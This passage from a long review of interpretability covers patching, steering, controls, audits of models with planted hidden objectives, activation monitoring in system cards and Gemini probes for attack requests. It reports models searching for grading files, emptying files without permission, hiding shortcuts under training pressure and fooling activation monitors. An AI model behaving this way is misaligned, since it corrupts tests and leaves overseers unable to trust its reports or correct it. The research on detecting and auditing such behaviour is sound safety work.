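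Nor does it show that the model needs this activation. To test that, the developer patches in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, which is the resampled ablation described above. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can give opposite results. Suppose the answer depends on two components, A and B, and the developer patches only A:

| How the model uses A and B | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
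|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No recovery | The answer breaks |
| Either is enough | The answer returns | No change |

A developer who tried only one direction would miss A in one of the two cases.

The logit difference can also rise just because a patch damages the competing answer. Suppose the corrupted run scores "Paris" at 9 and "Rome" at 10. A patch that lowers "Rome" to 6 and leaves "Paris" at 9 gives a difference of 3, and so the same recovery of 0.8. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two scores separately as well.

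The measured recovery also depends on the choice of measure. Converting the same logit differences into the probability of "Paris" against "Rome" gives 0.98, 0.27 and 0.95, which raises recovery from 0.8 to 0.96. Probabilities flatten out near 1, so the remaining gap looks smaller. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), an early comparison, found that changing the measure or the way of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation.

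Finally, patching finds only what differs between the prompts. The answer for both landmarks is a city, so whatever makes the model answer with a city is the same in both runs, and patching doesn't detect it.

### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

Here *v* is a direction for some behaviour, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the behaviour. The standard way to get *v* is to collect pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without, and average the differences between their hidden states:

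v = average of (h_with − h_without)

If the examples with flattering answers average (2, 3) and the others average (1, 1), then *v* is (1, 2). With α = 2, a hidden state of (4, 0) becomes (6, 4).

In that example the added vector, (2, 4), is longer than the original hidden state, so the later layers receive input very different from what they usually get. As α grows, the model's text tends to get worse. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj chose strengths meant to lower scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests by at most 3 percentage points, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, still rose by 6.6% on average. The increase tended to be larger when the added vector was longer relative to the usual hidden state (a rank correlation of 0.82).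 Accuracy on school maths problems, which this limit did not cover, fell by 10 points on average, though the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

Developers can also steer a model by scaling a single neuron. Arora and colleagues gave a model questions whose answers were state capitals and scaled one neuron between zero and twice its normal value. In most examples, they could change the answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

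But adding a vector to a model's activations can change its answer even if the vector does not represent the correct answer in ordinary runs. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers kept a task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them. Part of it stayed tied to the same word, so the vector was partly promoting that word instead of representing the correct answer.

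### Backup components

A component can be important even if ablating it has little effect. In the Mary and John task, some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, other heads that normally contribute little compensate for part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups offset about 70% of the lost effect. With that much compensation, ablating a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9.

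SAE features have the same problem, because the SAE may split one idea over several features and the model may represent it at several tokens. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour the researchers already knew was tied to it, so they used steering instead. Another option is to ablate a group of related features together, provided the control group is equally large.

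### The subspace illusion

A patch can also produce the right answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues described such a case in 2023, when they patched a subspace of an activation (a chosen direction within it) instead of the whole activation.

A two-number example shows how this can happen. The first number records the city, 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every normal prompt, but the later layers would answer "Paris" if it were positive. On normal prompts, the model gets its answer from elsewhere in the network.

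The activation is (1, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−1, 0) on the Colosseum prompt. Now patch only along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The clean activation measures 0.71 along that diagonal and the corrupted one −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times the diagonal:

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The second number is now 1 and the model answers "Paris", because the patch used the first number, which the model ignores, to switch on the second, which was dormant. The developer might wrongly conclude that the diagonal stores the city. In this case, copying the whole activation exposes the mistake. It gives (1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the model still answers "Rome".

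In a reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues disputed how often this occurs in practice. The question is hard to settle because nobody knows which patches in a real model work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, and the researchers could tell exactly when a patch relied on them.

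One method uses training to search for the best direction to patch. On a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", three kinds of planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range, and for these kinds, 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. These pathways were easier for the training to use than the model's own mechanism.

Checking whether the patched activation looked normal didn't help identify false successes. On the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to the model's normal activations than genuine patches were. A better test was to hold every later neuron within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer and see how much of the effect disappeared. This identified most of the false successes, but it was much less reliable for a fourth kind of pathway, in which each neuron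 stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen then ran the test on the original models, without planted pathways. For ordinary patches, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. This gives the reply some support, though the test would have missed nearly all pathways of the fourth kind. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when the search excluded the direction it had originally found and the main directions in which the activations vary. Developers should be most careful with a direction found after the obvious ones have been ruled out.

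### One prompt template

Researchers often build all their test prompts from one template, so their conclusion may hold only for that template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studies how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers searched separately for each prompt's circuit, the set of connected components in the model that does the task. Prompts from the same template gave similar circuits, but the circuits from two groups of templates had almost no overlap. An average over both groups could therefore describe a circuit that the model never uses as a whole.

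### Controls to demand

A reader of a causal claim can ask for five controls:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random directions or features of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have done the same |
| Held-out prompts, including other templates | The result fits only the prompts used to find it |
| Several random seeds | One lucky or unlucky draw |
| A simple baseline, such as a prompt | An easier method does as well |
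| The same analysis on a network with random weights | The method finds an explanation in anything |

A developer can make a random direction by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and scaling the vector to the length of the real one. A random direction may still have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the kinds of events a model writes about, one random direction moved the result by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The developer should therefore compare the real direction with random ones as well as with an unsteered model. One random direction is too few. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses 48, none of which matched the real one's effect. That gives a *p*-value of 1/49, or about 0.02, the lowest possible with 48 comparisons.

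A random direction is sometimes too weak a control. In the steering study with the changed labels, a random direction had an effect of 0.18 in Qwen, compared with 0.54 for the vector meant for the task. But three other meaningful directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so the effect wasn't specific to the task. Controls for SAE features need to be about as active as the feature being tested, because ablating a feature that is off does nothing. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature with five others of similar strength at the same positions.

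Control results can also vary with the random seed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares chosen attention heads in Pythia 1B with a random set of heads. Ablating the random set gave a score of 36% with the original seed, but eight new seeds gave an average of 8% and a maximum of 28%. The original control was an outlier, which a single run could not have shown.

A simple baseline for steering is to ask the model for the behaviour in the prompt. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures. Steered outputs scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones.

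*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using random networks as a comparison. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to emotional photographs in a dead fish. The paper cites the SAE result described earlier, along with work in which probes and even causal methods found plausible explanations in untrained networks.

### How often explanations survive

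Several recent studies have applied such controls, with mixed results. They test different things, so there is no single survival rate.

Steering with Raj's directions moved the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1 on held-out examples, while random directions of equal length and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Steering preserved other abilities less reliably. When Raj allowed a loss of 3 percentage points on the three protected tests, 40 of 55 steering settings kept both their effect and the required accuracy on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 did. Raj notes that the strict statistical test may explain some of these failures.

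Published circuits can reproduce a model's correct answers but miss most of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested several circuits for the Mary and John task, including the original hand-traced one, by replacing the activations outside each circuit with their averages. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring some omitted attention heads raised agreement on held-out prompts the model got wrong from 14.2% to 75.1%, and barely changed agreement on those it got right. The circuits had left out part of the model's computation, and tests made up mostly of prompts the model got right had hidden the omission.

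A replication can also succeed only in part. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) revisits the finding that a model writing rhyming verse chooses its rhyme word in advance, at the line break. On smaller open models, the intervention produced the same pattern of effects, but no probe found the planned-word features described in the original study. Because the original study used a different model, this result doesn't refute it. The result shows that two models can respond alike to an intervention without evidence that they share a mechanism.

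In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), all eight groups of features that qualified for testing passed a steering test, but most of their scores overlapped with those of the control groups. Only one of the eight also had separate evidence in its favour.

Many interpretability papers report no test that could have counted against their claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten prominent papers and found none that properly tested whether its causal assumptions were false, although three did so in part. They picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Their underlying point, which doesn't depend on the count, is that more than one mechanism can often produce the change measured after an ablation or a patch.

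## Using inspection to find and fix faults during development

Inspection must be sound, and it must also justify the extra effort, because developers can read a model's replies much more easily than its activations. Researchers compare the two methods by planting a fault in a model, keeping it secret, and counting how often people or AI agents find it with different tools.

### Searching for planted faults

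Marks and colleagues describe the best-known exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

With only four teams, it's hard to tell how much the tools mattered and how much the investigators' skill did. A team also can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and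 pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data by meaning were key to the agents' success. In one run, interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this. But Anthropic had also used this task to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

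#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for half and, for the rest, a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

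An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each set included ordinary chat and usually one extra tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Needs activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, inputs written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
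| Model writes the user's side of the chat, inputs written by a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the reply, inputs written by a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The five tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they reduced the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

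One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation. On the version from the easiest group, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose features pointed it towards AI governance, and in 14 with an Activation Oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two text-only tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent discover this. When the helper model had that model write the user's side of the chat, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour from this.

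A tool can also provide the right evidence without helping the agent. On the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering hurt the agent's investigations because the steered models' answers often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

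#### Why the text-only tools do so well

Planted faults often show up in what a model writes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in a set of models and measured how often each model mentioned its bias. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of an auditor that could see only text. A benchmark full of models that often mention their biases will therefore make white-box tools look unnecessary.

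*Pando* (2026) controlled whether a model explained itself faithfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gave text-only and white-box methods the same transcript and budget. When the explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. White-box tools have more room to help when a model's explanations are missing or false. In a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, text-only access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

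Planted faults can also make white-box tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be more spread out.

Anthropic has also tested its full pre-release audit on planted faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and didn't flag either of two harmless models. The three models weren't trained to hide the sabotage, so this was an easier test than the 2025 exercise.

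### White-box checks before release

Nobody knows in advance what faults a new model has, so the findings of a pre-release check can't be compared with a known answer. Anthropic publishes some of these checks in its system cards, the reports that describe how it tested each model.

#### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests that tempted it to misbehave, but it often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company investigated whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

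Anthropic first ran an early training snapshot and the final model on the same prompts, then ranked SAE features by how much their activation increased from the snapshot to the final model. The feature whose activation increased most on a set of artificial temptation scenarios represented fake or suspicious content. Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about being tested.

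Researchers then steered against this feature and other directions related to testing or fiction. Without steering, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of 100 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Steering against any of the directions made it mention testing less, and steering against some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random SAE features of equal size produced no misbehaviour. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

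The same features explained little of the variation in ordinary runs. Anthropic tried to use the feature activations to predict which of 1,000 responses from the early snapshot were bad. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore seems to be one of several reasons behaviour improved during training.

Anthropic also compared models using only their output scores for each possible next token:

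amplified score = final + α × (final − earlier)

If the word "test" scores 2 in the earlier model and 3 in the final one, setting α to 1 raises the score to 4. Text generated from the amplified scores exaggerates whatever changed between the models. In the temptation scenarios, this text mentioned testing more often and, in many cases, sooner. A developer can therefore discover, without reading any activations, that a model has become more aware of tests. The steering experiments added evidence that this awareness affects behaviour.

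#### Claude Mythos Preview

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes monitoring activations on a large scale during training. It chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, then regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a text about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

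In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for the grading criteria of its own task and found them. In another, it had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame fired as it planned this. The flag also led Anthropic to a bug in the training scenario that had left the deletion tool missing. A monitor reading only the transcripts might have caught both episodes, since the text showed the actions. Anthropic presents them as case studies and doesn't count how many problems only the activations revealed.

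The evidence is clearer for test awareness that the model doesn't mention. Anthropic applied an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words, just before each reply in its automated behaviour tests. After Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of being tested, and in most of these the model had not written about it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal coding work, the figure was about 0.3%. But verbalisers can invent details, and a separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic put more trust in cases that both methods flagged.

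The company also looked at why the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering the model towards frustration or caution made these actions less likely, while steering it towards calm, positive emotions made them more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. A developer who tried to prevent these actions by making the model calmer could therefore have caused more of them.

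#### Later models

According to the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. A summary of the card by the technology vendor Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in coding environments where the model could easily exploit the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed signs of unspoken awareness of grading, nearly always visible only in the activations. In these episodes the model presented its work differently, for example by hedging more, but the awareness did not affect the code itself.

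### Tracing a fault to the training data

After finding a fault, a developer can try to work out which stage of training caused it. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut off transcripts just before a bad action and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had become more common during post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), while deception and destructive actions had become slightly less common. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts came from a post-trained model and could have made the pretrained one more likely to misbehave.

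Anthropic had much less success using the model's internal representations to explain these changes. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training, so a rise in that feature's activation could mean different things at different checkpoints. In some cases, it worked better to search the text of the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour, which turned up training examples that had rewarded something very similar.

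Activations can also give clues about data that a developer can't search. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

### How accurate are Gemini's probes?

Production monitoring has a narrower aim than an audit because the developer already knows what to look for. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes based on this work.

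Most of the difficulty came from inputs unlike the training data. Apart from one comparison, the researchers trained the probes without very long prompts, because handling those activations raised training costs 22-fold. They then tested them on several kinds of new input, including ordinary requests and attacks inside prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last column below shows Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same text with instructions to classify it:

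| Test inputs | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
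| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The linear probe averages its scores over every token, so a long prompt drowns out a short attack. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 100-token attack on its own averages 5. With 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around it, the average is

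(100 × 5 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,100 ≈ −1

and the probe misses it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still missed most attacks in long prompts.

Using the highest-scoring tokens instead avoids the dilution but can cause false alarms. If an ordinary token had a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. One probe of this type wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so a single stray token matters less but a short attack still produces a high score.

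This solved the problem of length, but the selected probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, about twice as many as Flash missed. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language-model classifiers, but in their main results both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have a lower weighted error than any probe. The differences are small and the uncertainty is large. The main argument for probes is that they are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

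In the combined system, the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the system's weighted error was lower than that of either method alone, although the error bars overlapped. Such a system could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would flag 7,000 of every million ordinary requests, so a second check is useful before the system blocks anyone.

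### Training on a reading

A developer can also use a probe's score as a reward in training. This is attractive when no simple program can check a reply. Such a program can verify the answer to a sum, but finding false statements in a long biography takes a person or a large model with web search.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at Goodfire, the interpretability company. They wanted Gemma 3 12B to invent fewer facts. Their system works in four steps:

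1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response. A probe on the copy's activations estimates whether it is a good retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce responses with high rewards.

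Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for training the probes, with web search to check the facts. The reward also includes two scores from the original Gemma:

reward = readability × relevance × probe score

The overall score is the product of the three scores, so a response that scores 0.9, 1 and 0.8 gets 0.72. An unreadable response gets close to zero even if its probe score is high.

#### Results

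The full system reduced false claims by 58%, which Prasad and colleagues divide into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its own text makes it more careful afterwards | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with false claims directly | 13 |

Only the first part remains if someone uses the trained model without the probes. Using the probes and corrections with the original model, without further training, gave a reduction of roughly 31%. So the probes were useful as a monitor before anyone trained on them, and training added to the reduction.

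The probes detected 56% of the false claims. The model corrected 22% of the detected claims and properly retracted another 36%, so about two-thirds of all false claims went unrepaired.

When the probes chose the best of 256 responses, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma, the model being probed, graded its own responses in words. Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

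The side effects were small. The trained model made about 63 factual claims per reply, the same as before, so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and most other benchmark scores barely changed. In rare cases, repeated corrections caused the text to break down.

#### The objection

A model rewarded for a high probe score may learn to produce the score without the behaviour it is meant to measure. The probe would then be a worse monitor, and the model would be no better. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this objection and cite *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), which covers activations that evade monitors.

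The main defence against the model learning to fool the probe is to run the probe on a frozen copy. Suppose a probe scores an activation by its first number, and a false correction produces (1, 4). If the probe ran on the model being trained, training could shift that activation to (3, 4) while the text stayed false. The frozen copy always gives the same activation for the same text, so the trained model can raise its score only by writing something different. It could still learn to write false text that scores well, which is partly why the reward also includes readability and relevance.

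Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning to correct mistakes was easier for the model than evading the probe. Two results support this conclusion. Gemini, which could look facts up, also found fewer false claims, so the improvement wasn't limited to the probe's own scores. And the reward probes picked out good responses as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's.

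This result covers one behaviour in one fairly small model after 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could change it. The evaluation also used much the same Gemini setup that had labelled the probes' training data. If Gemini regularly marked a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes could learn to reward that kind of claim and the evaluation would not detect the error. The researchers checked examples by hand to reduce this risk.

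In October 2026, Google reported a failure of the kind the objection predicts in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, but it concerned written reasoning, not activations. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The Goodfire result suggests that activations sometimes respond differently to such pressure.

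Anthropic took the more cautious approach with Claude Mythos Preview and never used feature activations directly as a reward, though it sometimes fixed training problems that it had found by inspecting features. This puts much less optimization pressure on the activations than rewarding them directly, but some pressure remains if a team keeps adjusting the training until a feature stops activating.

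### What to do about a suspicious feature

Suppose a "strategic manipulation" feature activates while a model looks for the files that will be used to grade its work. A team can investigate in five steps.

1. **Reproduce it.** Save the exact tokens and the checkpoint, cut the transcript just before the action, and let the model continue many times. Count how often it looks for the files, judging by its commands and not by the feature. If it does so in 5% of runs, 16 runs have a 44% chance of missing it, while 59 runs reduce that chance to about 5%. Also check whether the feature fires when the model merely reads about manipulation.

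2. **Test the cause.** Steer with the feature in both directions, at several strengths, and compare the results with random features of equal size. One strength isn't enough. In Claude Mythos Preview, steering either towards or away from an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced attempts to find login credentials. Steering towards it made the model refuse the task, and steering away made it use ordinary methods. If steering has no effect, the feature may still be a useful alarm, but the team has no evidence that it drives the behaviour.

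3. **Trace it to the data.** Run the same shortened transcripts through earlier checkpoints to see when the behaviour became common. Then search the training data from that period, first for the exact commands and then for similar episodes. Check the training environment as well, since a missing tool or an exposed grading file can reward a workaround.

4. **Fix the source.** Hide the grading files, remove or relabel the episodes that rewarded the search, and retrain from a checkpoint before the behaviour appeared. Keep the feature out of the reward so that it remains usable as a monitor. If retraining has to wait, the team can use the feature to flag new cases for review.

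5. **Recheck with something else.** Before starting the fix, set aside a measure that will play no part in it, such as new tasks with grading files in unfamiliar places and a log of every file the model opens. A quiet feature isn't enough, because further training can change what the feature does. Even if the model never opens a grading file in 100 new runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. Repeat the general ability tests too, in case the fix has damaged something unrelated.

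## Showing a model's internals to its users

A developer who finds a suspicious feature can repeat the run, compare it with random features and search the training data. Someone using a chatbot usually can't do any of this and has to decide what a label or percentage on the screen means. If the product also gives them a slider, they can change the model's activations without knowing what else this will affect.

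### Products and demonstrations

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had amplified one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In an example from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model is asked how to spend $10 and suggests driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison, in a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, found it "absurdly fun and weird". Users could switch to this version but couldn't choose another feature to amplify, and Anthropic took it offline after 24 hours.

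Goodfire, the interpretability company, gave users more choice. In *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, McGrath (2024) announced a desktop interface for steering Llama 3 8B. In December 2024 Goodfire followed it with Ember, a hosted service for steering larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B. *Mind the Coherence Gap* describes Ember's Auto Steer tool, which took a request such as "be funny", generated examples with and without that behaviour, found the SAE features that distinguished them, and chose a strength for each, so users didn't have to look for features by hand. Goodfire introduced a related tool in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* that let people edit images by changing an image model's activations. In February 2026 the company added a notice to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* stating that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface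 and API.

Neuronpedia still lets anyone steer chat and reasoning models with a feature or a vector of their own, at a strength they choose. In January 2026 it published a demonstration by Lu and colleagues (2026), *Assistant Axis*. The demonstration shows the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B beside a version with activation capping, which limits how far the activations can drift from the model's usual assistant behaviour. Users can read prepared conversations about topics such as isolation and tax fraud, or try their own.

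Guide Labs, another interpretability company, launched a chatbot called Clarity in June 2026 as an invitation-only preview. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) shows how users can click on part of a reply to open a panel listing the concepts behind it, such as "Wildlife" for an answer about African animals, along with similar passages from the training data. Users can also search for a concept, amplify or suppress it, and compare the new answer with the old one.

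Clarity doesn't need an SAE, because Guide Labs built the concepts into its model, Steerling-8B, during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that just before the output step, the model rebuilds its hidden state as a sum:

rebuilt state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 known concepts, each with a label, and about three times as many unknown concepts, which it learned without labels. The input to its output step is the sum of a part from known concepts, a part from unknown concepts and a remainder. Because the output step is linear, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into the same three parts. For example, a score of 5 for "lion" might consist of 1.5 from known concepts, 3 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

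### A chatbot that shows its guesses about the user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to seeing a model's internals. Their system, TalkTuner, ran on Llama 2 Chat 13B. A dashboard next to the chat showed estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, inferred from the model's activations.

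#### Building the probes

The researchers couldn't find suitable real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat generate 13,900, each with a user assigned one trait, such as being an adolescent. As a check, they had GPT-4 infer the trait from the text. Its answer matched the assigned label in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't reliably infer education. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because, among other problems, gender identity was mixed up with sexual orientation in the data and the resulting probes.

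To read a trait, the software adds a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's latest message and records the residual stream at the added sentence's last token. A linear probe for each category then turns the stream's 5,120 numbers into a probability. At the best layers, these probes were right on 94% to 98% of invented conversations held out from training.

For the controls, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's own message, without the added sentence. The software steers the model with these probes' weights at layers 20 to 29. To test the controls, they wrote 30 questions for each trait and generated two answers to each, with opposite settings. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kind of user for 93% to 100% of the questions. Steering with the reading probes instead lowered this to 80% to 93%, so the directions that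 detected traits best were not the most effective for changing them.

#### The participants

Nineteen people took part, 11 women and 8 men. Sixteen were students or researchers and ten had a master's or doctoral degree, so they weren't typical of chatbot users. They asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. Each person used an ordinary chatbot, a version with the dashboard, and one that also had the dashboard's controls. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires and gave a short interview.

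Every trait started as "unknown". As the conversation continued, the dashboard showed the most likely category with a percentage. In the version with controls, participants could pin a category at 0% or 100% and have the chatbot rewrite its answer.

After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below its accuracy on invented conversations. The researchers couldn't check its guesses about socioeconomic status because they didn't ask participants about it. Eight participants were surprised that the model had an internal representation of them or that it was so accurate. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 6.1 for wanting to see the guesses and 6.0 for wanting the controls.

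### Labels that leave something out

A user of Clarity sees a concept's label but not the numbers behind it, so the label has to be accurate. Madsen and colleagues describe a failure called concept leakage, in which a concept carries information that its label doesn't mention. Their example is a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The software would calculate the concept's contribution correctly, but the user wouldn't know that gender had affected the output.

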